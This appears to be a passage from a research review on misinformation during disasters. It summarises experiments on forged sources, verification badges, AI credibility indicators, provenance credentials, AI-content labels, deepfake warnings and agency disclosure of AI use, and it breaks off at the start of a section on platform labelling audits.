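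The name also changed what people said they would do. They were less likely to ask the sender for more information (1.55 against 1.78 on another scale from 0 to 4) and more likely to say nothing. They were no less likely to check the message online. In a disaster, asking fewer questions would help people act sooner on a real warning, but it would also let a forged one pass through a family's group chat unchallenged.

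Two features of the design probably made the logo more effective than it would be in ordinary use. Participants had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, which gave them plenty of time to notice the logo, and the BBC is by far the most trusted news organisation in the country. On the other hand, the topics were familiar, and people may already have had opinions on them. Someone who reads that a dam has failed usually has no prior opinion about the dam and may depend more on the source's name.

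Vaccari and colleagues warn that forgeries can damage an outlet's reputation, but they did not ask participants whether they trusted the BBC less afterwards. The damage would depend on whether people learn that the message was false and, if they do, whether they blame the forger or the BBC. People who have fallen for a forged order from an emergency agency may hesitate to follow a real one later.

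### Why the identity must be hard to fake

A good reputation is useful to readers only if most messages under a name come from its owner. Let s be the share of messages carrying an agency's name that someone has forged. Then:

chance that a named message is true = (1 − s) × accuracy of genuine messages + s × accuracy of forgeries

In an invented example, 98 per cent of the agency's own messages are true and 5 per cent of forgeries happen to be true. Without forgeries, a reader who trusts the agency's name is right 98 per cent of the time. If forgers write 10 per cent of the messages bearing its name, this falls to 89 per cent, and if they write 30 per cent, it falls to 70 per cent. If 70 per cent of anonymous posts are also true, a message bearing the agency's name is then no more likely to be true than an anonymous one.

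The agency can do little about forgeries by being more careful with its own messages. If 30 per cent of the messages bearing its name are forged, making sure that all its own messages are true would raise the chance that a message bearing its name is true only from 70 to about 72 per cent. Making the name harder to forge would help much more, as signalling theory predicts.

A sender's name is easiest to forge when a message has no link to the account that first posted it. A forwarded WhatsApp message may not show who originally wrote it, as Vaccari and colleagues note, and people also copy text from websites without the address. Screenshots shared on public platforms lack this link too. In August 2024, during riots in Britain, Elon Musk amplified a post containing an invented *Daily Telegraph* headline. Readers can check a message with the agency it names, through its website or by phone,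 but during a flood the website may be slow and the phone line busy.

### Verification badges

Platforms introduced badges to solve this identity problem. According to the Tufts Security & Privacy Lab (2024), platforms historically reserved badges for notable people and institutions, such as celebrities, journalists and government bodies, and checked the holder's government identification. Such a badge showed that an account belonged to the weather service, for example, but not that its forecasts were right.

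Most users seem to understand the difference. In two online studies run a year apart, with 748 and 2,041 participants, Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues found that the badge had no significant effect on people's willingness to share a tweet or act on it (*Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?*, 2019). Stephanie Edgerly and Emily Vraga likewise found that Twitter users did not treat the badge as a sign of credibility when judging news. Users cared more about whether the source shared their politics or had no clear bias, according to George Mason University's *Verification on Twitter does not signal credibility for consumers, says Mason researcher* (2019). Vraga suggested separate badges for celebrities and news organisations, so that readers could see what kind of source had posted.

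The accounts in the studies by Vaidya and colleagues were unfamiliar to participants. Learning that a stranger is who they claim to be gives a reader little reason to believe them. A badge should be more useful when the reader already trusts the name and needs to tell a real sender, such as the National Weather Service, from an impostor, but these studies did not test that.

Badges for expertise are more likely to mislead. *Virtual lab coats* describes two experiments in which posts carried a verified credential that was either relevant to the topic or not. People's first reactions followed no clear pattern. After the researchers explained what the badges meant, participants confused the authenticity of the source with the credibility of the message. They also gave more credence to posts from people with a verified credential, even an irrelevant one. People might therefore give a verified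 surgeon's post about an earthquake more credence than it deserves. These errors appeared only after the explanation, which is discouraging for teaching the public about badges.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, offer more evidence that people rely on verified experts. Their participants judged health headlines after seeing verdicts from earlier participants and from one "expert". The researchers had invented the expert's verdicts and made half of them wrong. In one experiment, they told participants that the experts had only claimed to have relevant training. A correct expert verdict then multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3, compared with an incorrect verdict. In another experiment, where participants believed that the researchers had checked the experts' degrees, the figure was about 1.8. Verification therefore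 appears to have made people rely more on advice that was wrong half the time, although the comparison is between two separately recruited groups.

In November 2022 Twitter (now X) began selling its verification badge, the blue tick, to subscribers, at first for about $8 a month. The badge no longer reliably showed that anyone had checked the holder's identity, because an impostor could now get one with a working payment card instead of having to pass a check of government documents.

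Readers may not have adjusted to the sale of badges. In a study of hypothetical verification rules, participants found posts from verified accounts more credible if only notable accounts qualified and the platform reviewed government documents. Whether the account holder had paid made no difference to credibility, though participants strongly objected to payment. But if badges already had little influence on belief, selling them cannot have made the average reader much more gullible. The change mainly hurts careful readers who used the badge to identify an agency's real account during an emergency.

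### Source ratings and AI verdicts

A source rating gives readers more information than a badge because someone has assessed the outlet's record. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate the reliability of news sites, displays its ratings next to links in search results and social media feeds. Aslett, Guess and colleagues tested these ratings in a field experiment, *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions* (2022), with 3,337 survey respondents and browsing data from 968 of them. After three weeks, the ratings had not detectably changed how much news people got from unreliable sites. They also did not reduce belief in popular false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. There were signs of improvement among the people who had been reading the most misinformation, but this group was small enough that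 the average could easily hide a change.

Ratings would help even less with most disaster content, because they cover established websites, and a flood video usually comes from a resident, a relative or a new account.

An AI system can instead predict whether each post is true. In the first experiment by Lu and colleagues, half of the participants saw an AI prediction for each headline, and the prediction was always right. The predictions greatly increased the gap between the shares of true and false headlines that people believed, and they helped most when the expert was wrong. Because a perfect system shows only the upper limit of the benefit, the researchers also tested systems that were right 80 and 55 per cent of the time. The 80 per cent system still improved people's judgements, though much less, and the 55 per cent system did not help.

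The participants could not tell when the AI was wrong, and its mistakes lowered their accuracy more than its correct predictions raised it. In the researchers' statistical model of this experiment, a participant with no AI would judge about 56 per cent of headlines correctly. A correct prediction raises this to about 70 per cent, but a wrong one lowers it to about 31 per cent. The AI must therefore be right more than about 64 per cent of the time to improve people's accuracy.

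That standard is easy to meet for old health claims, and today's models are far better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the 80 per cent system. It could be harder to meet in the first hours of a disaster. No model can check whether a levee broke ten minutes ago if no reliable source has reported it, and the most dangerous mistake would be labelling a genuine evacuation order false. When the 80 per cent system wrongly labelled real news fake, participants became less willing to share it.

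A system might avoid this by judging the source rather than the claim. *More Than Just Warnings* (Tang, Rohles and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 537 people. Some indicators were based on a post's content, such as its writing style or fit with scientific consensus, and others on its context, such as the source's reputation or other users' reactions. Both kinds helped people judge posts and changed their opinions about equally. Indicators that gave a probability led to more nuanced opinions than those that gave a plain "true" or "false". A message such as "unconfirmed, from an account with no history" might therefore be more useful in the first hours of a disaster than a verdict the system cannot support.

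### Provenance credentials

A provenance credential is harder to forge than a logo, but it can help only readers who understand what it certifies. Feng and colleagues tested this in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), an online experiment with 595 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants judged images and videos in a simulated social media feed, with and without information about each item's origin and editing history.

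The credentials often made people doubt deceptive items, as their designers intended, especially when they revealed that someone had combined several images into one. But some credentials in the experiment were incomplete or invalid, and these sometimes led people to disbelieve honest content because they confused the state of the credential with the truth of the picture. A credential can fail for innocent reasons, such as when someone crops a photograph in an app that does not support the standard. If people react to flood pictures in the same way, a resident who crops a genuine photograph before posting it could be believed less than one whose picture never had a credential.

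The likely remedy is wording that separates the two questions, such as "the editing record is incomplete" instead of a red cross or the word "invalid". Clearer wording would not help with pictures that have no credential, which in a disaster could include most witnesses' pictures.

### Who should correct an AI-made rumour?

None of these experiments concerned a disaster, but one project does. In *Combating AI-generated misinformation in public communication after large-scale crises*, Zhuang and Ma (2025) set out to study how the source of a correction affects people who have seen AI-made falsehoods after a natural disaster. Ma described the design in McVerry's interview, *Combating AI-generated crisis misinformation*. Half of the groups learn that AI generated the content. In each half, the correction then comes from an official agency (such as FEMA, the US federal emergency agency), a news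 organisation or a social media user.

The researchers planned to measure how serious people think AI-made misinformation is, how able they feel to stop it spreading and how much they think it affects them. These measures come from a theory of when people act on a problem. The project page listed no results at the end of May 2026.

The experiment could settle whether emergency agencies need to correct rumours themselves. If most of a correction's effect comes from telling people that AI made the rumour, a neighbour's correction may work about as well as FEMA's. If the label helps only when the correction comes from an official source, agencies would have to respond themselves, which many struggle to do quickly. As Ma describes it, though, the experiment covers only misinformation. Without true posts for comparison, it could not show whether the same label also makes people doubt a genuine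 plea for help. It also rests on the assumption that a correction in FEMA's name comes from FEMA, though a forger can fake a correction as easily as a warning.

### When the agency itself uses AI

Real agencies now use AI to write messages, as the Alabama county manager did for the graphic about a "sting jet", and they must decide whether to say so. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues tested how disclosure affects people's reactions, using a sample of 1,500 American adults in December 2024. Each participant saw four real posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, on health topics such as strep throat and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, all the posts had been made without AI. Any difference in reactions therefore came from what the researchers told participants about AI, not from the quality of the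 writing.

| Group | What participants learned |
| --- | --- |
| No disclosure | Nothing about AI |
| Denial | The agency had not used AI |
| Early disclosure, "edited" | AI had edited the message |
| Early disclosure, "generated" | AI had generated the message |
| Late disclosure | After all four messages, that news reports had revealed the CDC's undisclosed use of AI |

Early disclosure of AI use lowered the credibility of the messages by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, but people still found them highly credible, with an average rating of 6.12. Saying that AI had only edited the text was no better than saying that AI had generated it. Denying the use of AI was not clearly better than saying nothing, so participants probably had not suspected AI.

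People who saw an early disclosure also learned less from the messages. Long and colleagues report a 17 per cent loss, but that figure appears to describe the odds of answering a question correctly, not the amount of information people retained. Participants answered 6.3 of eight questions correctly on average, and a 17 per cent fall in the odds would lower that score by about a quarter of a question. This would matter little for a message about hearing loss, but it could matter if people forgot the location of a shelter.

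Late disclosure lowered the CDC's trustworthiness by half a point more than early disclosure did, and people also saw the agency as less transparent. The paper is inconsistent about whether early disclosure harmed the agency. According to the results section, disclosure reduced the CDC's trustworthiness by 0.18 points, but according to the discussion section, early disclosure had no effect on the CDC. Both could be true if the 0.18 is an average over the early and late groups. With three groups of equal size, an extra drop of 0.50 in the late group would account for 0.17 of the 0.18.

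An agency that expects to issue only one warning would therefore lose least by not disclosing its use of AI, provided that nobody found out. But emergency agencies issue warnings every season and need people to trust the next one, so they have more to lose from being found out than from the small drop in a message's credibility that disclosure causes. Long and colleagues also consider undisclosed use ethically questionable, and suggest avoiding AI in health messages unless its benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

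These findings may not carry over fully to emergencies, because the topics were uncontroversial and nobody had to act immediately. A reader deciding whether to leave home may care less about who drafted an evacuation order, or may insist that a person checked it. The late disclosure in the experiment was also a news report about deliberate concealment, which is worse than a forgotten label.

The messages also contained no mistakes, unlike the sting-jet graphic. Other researchers have designed an experiment in which 420 people from a disaster-prone community see a hurricane alert from an AI or a person, with the correct or a wrong shelter address. They expected a mistake by AI to reduce trust and willingness to follow the advice more than the same mistake by a person. They had no results to report when they presented the design in July 2025. Because they chose an error that local people would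 easily recognise, the experiment can measure how people react to a mistake they notice, but not how many would follow a wrong route without noticing.

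## Experiments on AI labels, warnings and corrections

Most people cannot reliably recognise AI-generated text or pictures by looking at them. A label can tell them, provided that whoever applies it knows how the content was made. The European Union's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act both include rules on visibly labelling AI-made media. But an AI label describes only how a picture was made, not whether the flood it shows happened, which is what a reader in a disaster wants to know. The label's usefulness therefore depends largely on what readers infer from it about the truth of the post.

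### The case for labels

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the evidence in favour of labels. It reports two experiments conducted with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-made picture that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. One post claimed that Donald Trump had confronted police officers during his arrest. Some participants saw the post unaltered, and others saw it with a label in a small banner underneath. They then answered unrelated questions before rating how far they believed the claim.

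Every label lowered belief. In the first experiment, a banner reading "AI-Generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. These effects are modest. If belief follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.14 standard deviations moves the average reader from the 50th to the 44th percentile of people who saw no label.

Wittenberg and colleagues separate process-based labels, such as "AI-Generated", from harm-based labels, such as "False", because their aims differ. A process-based label succeeds if readers learn how the picture was made, even if they still share it. A harm-based label should make them believe it less and share it less. The "AI-Generated" banner had no detectable effect on people's willingness to share, like or comment on the post in either experiment. This is a problem only if the label is meant to stop a false flood picture from spreading,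 rather than just to inform people.

The second experiment combined the two kinds of message. The averages that Wittenberg and colleagues report imply that the AI message alone lowered belief by about 0.23 standard deviations, and that a notice that the picture "could mislead people" lowered it by about 0.21. Together they lowered it by 0.34, more than either alone but less than the sum of the two.

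On average, participants said that every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, even labels that mentioned only how the picture was made. Judging truth from how a picture was made was safe here because all the pictures were misleading, but the experiments cannot show how the same labels would affect judgments of true posts.

### Labels on true posts and real photographs

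Höltervennhoff and colleagues paired AI-made and human-made images with both true and false claims. In April 2025, each participant said whether they believed the claims in 24 posts, six of each combination. The researchers divided the participants into three groups.

| Group | 12 posts with AI-made images | 12 posts with human-made images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | No labels | No labels |
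| Labelling | All labelled | No labels |
| Mislabelling | 8 labelled, 4 not | 4 wrongly labelled, 8 not |

The label "AI-Generated" appeared in black on white in the corner of the image. The researchers told the two groups shown labels that the platform had a system for marking images that might be AI-made. They told the control group only that some posts contained such images.

Labels might make people think harder about whether a claim is true, or might simply give them an answer. The researchers predicted the results for each case. If labels remind people to be careful in general, judgements of all posts should improve. If they make people look harder only at labelled posts, judgements of those posts should improve, whether the claims are true or false. If people take a label to mean "false" and its absence to mean "true", some judgements should improve and others should get worse.

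| Type of post | If labels prompt care everywhere | If labels prompt care about labelled posts | If people rely on the label | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI image, false claim | Better | Better | Better | Better |
| AI image, true claim | Better | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Human-made image, false claim | Better | No change | Worse | Worse |
| Human-made image, true claim | Better | No change | Better | No clear change |

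Labels also helped with posts that combined an AI image with a false claim, the only kind that Wittenberg and colleagues tested. People correctly rejected these claims 84.9 per cent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 per cent when it did not. But all three explanations predict this improvement. Their predictions differ for true claims with AI images and false claims with human-made images, and in both cases the results matched what reliance on the label predicts.

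Some of the posts resembled the material from Nepal. One used an AI image to illustrate the true claim that a single house had survived the Los Angeles wildfires while those around it burned down, much like the house in Nuwakot. Another used a photograph of a 2014 fire to support the false claim that a celebrity's mansion had just burned down, much like the recycled landslide video from Atami. The researchers did not analyse the disaster posts separately, so the results apply to each kind of post as a whole and not to these examples.

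Discernment (d') was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the two groups that saw labels, while response bias (c) did not differ measurably. Labels made people slightly worse at telling true from false, but no more sceptical overall. The fall in d' is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the pattern across the four kinds of post is much firmer evidence.

A fall in d' is a little surprising even if people rely on labels. Half of the true posts and half of the false ones had AI images, so labels should have lowered belief in both by about the same amount. Discernment fell because belief in true claims with AI images dropped, and belief in true claims with human-made images did not rise to make up for it.

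A real feed is unlikely to contain equal numbers of AI-made and human-made images, and the mix affects how labels work, just as it affects how well people spot AI by eye. To illustrate this with invented figures, suppose that without labels people believe 60 per cent of true posts and 40 per cent of false ones. Suppose also that a label lowers belief in a post by five percentage points, and that belief in an unlabelled post rises by two points when other posts are labelled.

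| True posts that are AI-made | False posts that are AI-made | True posts believed | False posts believed | d' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any share, no labels in use | Any share, no labels in use | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0.51 |
| 20% | 80% | 60.6% | 36.4% | 0.62 |
| 20% | 20% | 60.6% | 40.6% | 0.51 |
| 40% | 20% | 59.2% | 40.6% | 0.47 |

In the last row, relying on labels misleads people because honest posters use AI more than hoaxers do. This could happen if witnesses translate their posts with chatbots while hoaxers recycle old footage.

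### When the label is wrong

The mislabelling group also followed the labels, although a third of the posts were labelled wrongly. Compared with people who saw only correct labels, this group was worse at rejecting false claims with AI images and better at accepting true ones. This would be expected if AI labels push people towards answering "false", because some of the AI images this group saw had no label. The differences for human-made images were in the same direction but could have been due to chance, since each participant saw only four wrongly labelled ones.

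People could barely tell whether the labels were accurate. When asked afterwards, 72 per cent of the mislabelling group said they had noticed AI images without labels, but so did 67 per cent of the group in which every AI image was labelled. For wrongly labelled photographs, the figures were 53 and 49 per cent. Höltervennhoff and colleagues admit that the questions were leading, but this applied equally to both groups. Despite these suspicions, 76 per cent of the people who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms.

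About half of the participants thought that leaving an AI image unlabelled and labelling a real photograph as AI were equally bad mistakes. Of the rest, twice as many worried about unlabelled AI images as about wrongly labelled photographs. In focus groups before the experiment, a few people reasoned that a wrongly labelled photograph would be easier to correct because there would be other pictures of the same event. This makes sense for a football match or a state visit, but in the first hour after a landslide in a remote valley, there may be only one picture, and a wrong label could lead people to doubt the only evidence that a village needs help.

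### Do labels make unlabelled posts more believable?

The extra belief in false claims with human-made images looks like an implied truth effect, which researchers first described for warnings. When a platform marks some false stories as false, people become more willing to believe the false ones it missed, apparently because they assume someone has checked them.

That assumption can be reasonable. Let p be the share of posts that are false and m the share of false posts that carry a warning, and suppose that no true post carries one. Then:

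chance that an unmarked post is false = p(1 − m) ÷ [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)]

If 20 per cent of posts are false and the platform marks half of those, the chance that an unmarked post is false falls to 11 per cent, so readers are right to trust unmarked posts more. If the platform marks only 5 per cent of the false posts, the chance falls only to 19 per cent, and readers should trust unmarked posts barely more than before.

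AI labels justify even less extra trust in unlabelled posts. If 30 per cent of the true posts and 30 per cent of the false ones are AI-made, an unlabelled post is as likely to be false as it was before labelling, however many of the AI-made posts the platform labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations for the error. People may assume that the platform labels everything false, or the labels may draw their attention to AI and away from older tricks such as miscaptioned photographs.

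*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) did not find that AI labels affect how people rate unlabelled headlines. It reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw true and false news headlines laid out as Facebook posts. For each story, some people saw the original headline and others saw a version by ChatGPT. In the second experiment, the presence of AI labels changed ratings of unlabelled headlines by only 0.04 points on a six-point scale.

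This result does not rule out a spillover as large as the labels' direct effect. The margin of error around the 0.04 runs from −0.04 to 0.11, and the labels lowered ratings of the labelled headlines by only 0.11. The experiments also could not test the implied truth effect for warnings, because every false headline had a label in the group that saw "False" labels.

The results for labelled headlines agree with those for images. Altay and Gilardi found that an AI label lowered ratings of both true and false headlines, even when a person had written them. In the first experiment, the label lowered the perceived accuracy of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points. Without labels, people had rated these headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, so the label roughly cancelled their advantage. A "False" label had more than three times the effect of an AI label, which is a good reason to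 label a false flood rumour as false instead of only as AI-made.

Altay and Gilardi also found out why people rated these headlines lower. In their second experiment, some participants first read a definition of "AI-generated".

| What participants learned about "AI-generated" | Did the label lower ratings? |
| --- | --- |
| No definition | Yes |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style | No clear effect |
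| A journalist chose the topic and AI wrote a first draft | No clear effect |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | Yes |

In Altay and Gilardi's experiment, participants who got no definition reacted much like those told that AI had done everything, so they had probably assumed it had. For an emergency agency, this suggests naming the person responsible, for example with a notice that a duty officer wrote the alert and software translated it. Such a notice may not help, because in Long and colleagues' experiment on health messages, the word "edited" did no better than "generated". Their notice, however, described only the AI's part, whereas Altay and Gilardi's definitions also mentioned a journalist, and participants had to answer a question about the definition before continuing.

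### Why the results differ

Li and Yang (2024) tested AI labels on accurate and inaccurate articles and found no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share, according to the summary by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. In an experiment in China, 433 people rated eight posts about food safety and disease that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. When a red notice disclosed that AI had generated the text, participants found the true posts less credible and the false ones more credible.

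| Experiment | Material | Data from | Labelled true content | Labelled false content | Unlabelled content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | AI images | Late 2023 | Not tested | Believed less | Not tested |
| Altay and Gilardi | Headlines | 2023 and 2024 | Believed less | Believed less | No clear change |
| Experiment in China | Science posts | Spring 2024 | Believed less | Believed more | Not analysed |
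| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Posts with images | April 2025 | Believed less | Believed less | False claims believed more |

In all three experiments in the table that included true content, a label made people believe that content less. This is the most consistent result, and also the one emergency agencies would least welcome.

The difference over unlabelled content may come from the medium. Altay and Gilardi suggest that people assume by default that a person wrote a headline, so they learn nothing new from a missing label. But people know that a picture may be fake. If other images in the feed have labels, a missing label suggests that a camera took the picture. People tend to treat a photograph as proof that its caption is true, which is the same mistake that makes the Atami video persuasive.

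The Chinese result is harder to explain. One possible explanation is the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are objective, which may be more common in China, where attitudes to AI are more favourable. But attitudes cannot fully explain the result, because on one of the two topics even participants with strongly negative views of AI found the false posts more credible with the label, though by a smaller margin.

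The choice of posts offers a simpler explanation. After a pretest on a five-point scale, the researchers kept true posts that scored above 3.5 and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. A label that only made people less sure of their judgments would pull all their ratings towards the middle of the scale, lowering those for true posts and raising those for false ones. If so, the label made people worse at a distinction they had been drawing fairly well, without making them trust AI more. That would still be harmful in an emergency. The study used only four true and four false posts, so the result needs repeating before anyone bases policy on it.

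Wording also affects the size of the drop, as the gap between "AI-Generated" and "Manipulated" shows, but it is unlikely to turn a drop into a rise. The age of the data is a bigger worry. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that many Americans were still unfamiliar with generative AI in 2023. People who now use chatbots every day may no longer assume that "AI-generated" means a machine did everything, which could shrink the penalty for true content. But they have also seen far more AI fakes, which could increase it.

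### Telling people that a video is fake

A platform that has identified a fake can use a stronger notice than a corner label. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested written warnings that participants read before watching a video. In the first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, an invented local official appeared to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, with 223 people in the United Kingdom, an invented vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. The researchers filmed actors performing each script and also made a deepfake version.

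Before watching, some participants read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read a general warning that deepfakes exist. The table shows the share of participants who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
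| Fake confession to a bribe | 87% | 63% | 47% |
| Real confession to a bribe | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Fake confession to eating meat | 88% | Not tested | 56% |
| Real confession to eating meat | 83% | Not tested | 79% |

When a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words, only 10 per cent of participants in the second experiment thought Carter guilty because of the video. The fake therefore still heavily influenced viewers who had been warned about it. Some of them may have disbelieved the warning, but that is not the main reason for its influence. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of what he appeared to say in it.

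Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that transparency is not enough. The figures support this, but they also show that accurate, specific warnings can help a great deal. When only the fake confession carries a warning, viewers' d' rises from about zero to 1.3 for the bribe and to 0.8 for the burger. This is a far larger change than AI labels on social media posts produced, though each group had only 34 to 60 people, and they had nothing but the video to judge.

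The gain depends on the warnings being correct. When the researchers flagged the real bribery video as a deepfake, the share who relied on it fell from 90 to 66 per cent. A government that wanted to hide a dam failure could exploit this by calling genuine footage fake, a tactic researchers call the "liar's dividend".

General warnings did not make people more likely to think that the video was a deepfake, but people who read one thought Carter less guilty, even when the video was real. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against using general warnings. Emergency agencies and platforms that post general reminders to "beware of AI fakes" during a storm may be weakening people's belief in genuine footage.

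The researchers acknowledge that, because Carter is fictional and his guilt depends on the story, some participants may have treated the fake video as part of the plot. Flood footage of a real dam would avoid this problem, but people's actions might not show whether they believed the footage. Someone who moves uphill after seeing a flagged video of the dam bursting may not believe the video, and may only think that an unnecessary walk is better than a small chance of drowning.

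The reasons people gave for judging the video fake also suggest that warnings may become less effective. Of those who received the specific warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake, between 62 and 80 per cent in each experiment cited something in the video itself, such as visual defects. Fewer than half mentioned the warning. As generators improve and the defects disappear, people who rely more on what they see than on the warning may stop accepting it.

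*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that used an accusation instead of a confession. In the experiment, 1,250 people in the United Kingdom read about an invented hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake and its content "likely to be false" clearly reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no video.

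The researchers also varied the witness's accent. Contrary to their prediction, British viewers trusted an Indian accent more and were less likely to think the video fake. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people may notice oddities in an artificial voice more easily when it has a familiar accent. If so, viewers could find it especially hard to recognise a fake eyewitness to an earthquake abroad.

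### Disclaimers, advance warnings and debunking

The notices discussed so far label content as fake without explaining what is wrong with it. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared such notices with explanations. Across two experiments, 1,223 Americans read either a neutral article or a misleading one in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the misleading article, which in the second experiment included invented experts and statistics. Participants then answered questions that measured how much they relied on it.

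Changing the byline from "Alex Kennedy" to ChatGPT made no clear difference to how much people relied on the misleading article, even though the instructions repeated the author's name in bold. This is closer to Li and Yang's null result than to the small penalties for labelled headlines. The arguments in a full article may draw readers' attention away from its author, whereas a headline gives them little to judge by except its label.

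The researchers then tried several remedies on people who knew that ChatGPT was the author.

| Remedy | When people saw it | Effect on reliance on the article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes | After the article | None detected |
| A passage on why AI can be biased or invent evidence | Before the article | None detected in the first experiment; a small, uncertain fall in the second |
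| Debunking: the arguments are misleading, with criticisms of the theory | After the article | A clear but modest fall |
| Passage before and debunking after | Both | The largest fall |

The passage about AI's failings lowered people's trust in AI-generated information in general, but it did not reliably protect them from this article, perhaps because they knew too little economics to spot the flaws in its arguments. Similarly, a resident may learn to distrust AI and still be unable to judge whether a claim about the river's height is plausible.

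In the second experiment by Spearing and colleagues, debunking reduced reliance on the article by 0.36 standard deviations and the advance passage reduced it by 0.25, but they could not establish that debunking worked better. The reported test results imply a reduction of about 0.65 for the combination, roughly the sum of the separate effects. Spearing and colleagues write that the combination eliminated the article's influence. They detected no remaining influence, but the data were also compatible with a small one.

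An emergency agency could use the same combination by explaining how AI fakes work before the storm season and then correcting individual rumours as they appear. Correcting rumours is harder, because a debunking has to state what is wrong with a claim, and the agency may not know that on the first day of a flood. The explanations might also lower trust in AI-generated information generally, and people may then doubt a correct alert that an agency translated with a chatbot. The experiments could not measure this effect, because everyone who read the passage about AI's failings also read a misleading article rather than an accurate one.

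### Labels on a genuine alert

None of these experiments tested AI labels on evacuation orders or other alerts, but their results allow a rough estimate of how labels would affect belief in them. An AI label typically lowered belief in images and headlines by two to four percentage points. Suppose a county uses AI to translate a real evacuation order and sends it to 10,000 people. If a label lowers belief by three points, 300 fewer people will believe the order. The same label on a forged order sent to as many people would prevent 300 of them from believing it.

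If a label lowers belief in true and false alerts equally, it does more good than harm only when

share of AI-made alerts that are false × harm of believing a false one > share that are true × harm of doubting a true one

If 80 per cent of AI-made alerts are false, labels are worthwhile as long as doubting a true alert does less than four times as much harm as believing a false one. By this measure, a label is easily justified on a dramatic picture of a ruined town, but probably not on an evacuation order. A sensible platform might therefore label AI-made pictures freely, but give alerts from confirmed agencies a notice that identifies who is responsible for the content instead.

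Listing the evidence might also reduce the loss of trust caused by AI labels. Altay and Gilardi cite an experiment by Toff and Simon in which AI labels lowered readers' trust in news articles, but by much less when readers could see which sources the AI had used. An alert could likewise give the river gauge and the time of the reading, which would help readers in any case because they could check the reading themselves.

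The largest difference between these experiments and a disaster is time pressure. Participants sat at a screen, often viewing a single post or video, and none had to evacuate. Zhuang and Ma's planned experiment concerns natural disasters, but it includes no true posts. Under the dual-process theories, people in a hurry should rely on a label even more than Höltervennhoff's participants did. They may also miss it, since some of Wittenberg's participants said they had overlooked the banner at first even though they had only one post to look at.

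## Audits of labelling on social media platforms

In the experiments on labels, researchers chose which posts to label. On a real platform, an AI-made flood picture gets a label only if the maker of the AI tool, the platform and sometimes the person posting all take the necessary steps. Auditors have measured how often AI-made posts are labelled by searching for unlabelled ones and uploading their own AI-made files.

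### How a label reaches a post

When someone makes a picture of a flooded town, the image generator can record the use of AI in an ordinary metadata field, attach a provenance credential or embed a watermark. After the person uploads the picture, the platform's software looks for these signals and, if it recognises one, adds a label. The person can also disclose the use of AI when posting. The platform shows the label on the post itself or in its description.

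| Step | How it can fail |
| --- | --- |
| The generator marks the file | The tool adds no mark, or adds one that few platforms read |
| The file reaches the person who posts it | A screenshot, an edit or an earlier upload removes the mark |
| The platform reads the mark | Its software looks for a different kind of mark |
| The creator discloses the use of AI | The creator forgets, prefers not to or faces no rule that requires it |
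| The platform shows the label | The label sits in a description that viewers must open |
| Someone reposts the content | The copy arrives without the mark or the label |

Modest failure rates compound across steps. If a visible label depends on four of these steps and each works 80 per cent of the time, only about 41 per cent of AI-made posts will get one.

Some failures happen because companies use different formats. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, describes the situation in March 2026. Meta's generator used a standard metadata field, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently did not read. OpenAI and Google both attached C2PA credentials, but in different versions, and Pinterest recognised only OpenAI's. Instagram seemed to read the metadata field but not the credentials, while LinkedIn did the reverse. IPTC recommends that every generator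 use both the metadata field and C2PA credentials.

A video can lose its AI label when it is reposted. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) traced a fake clip of a nuclear-like explosion. Its creator had posted it on YouTube with a correct AI disclosure, but it later circulated on TikTok without one and was presented as real footage from Iran. The researchers use the term "synthetic citizen journalism" for clips that imitate a witness's phone footage of an explosion or natural disaster.

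### Four platforms in August and September 2026

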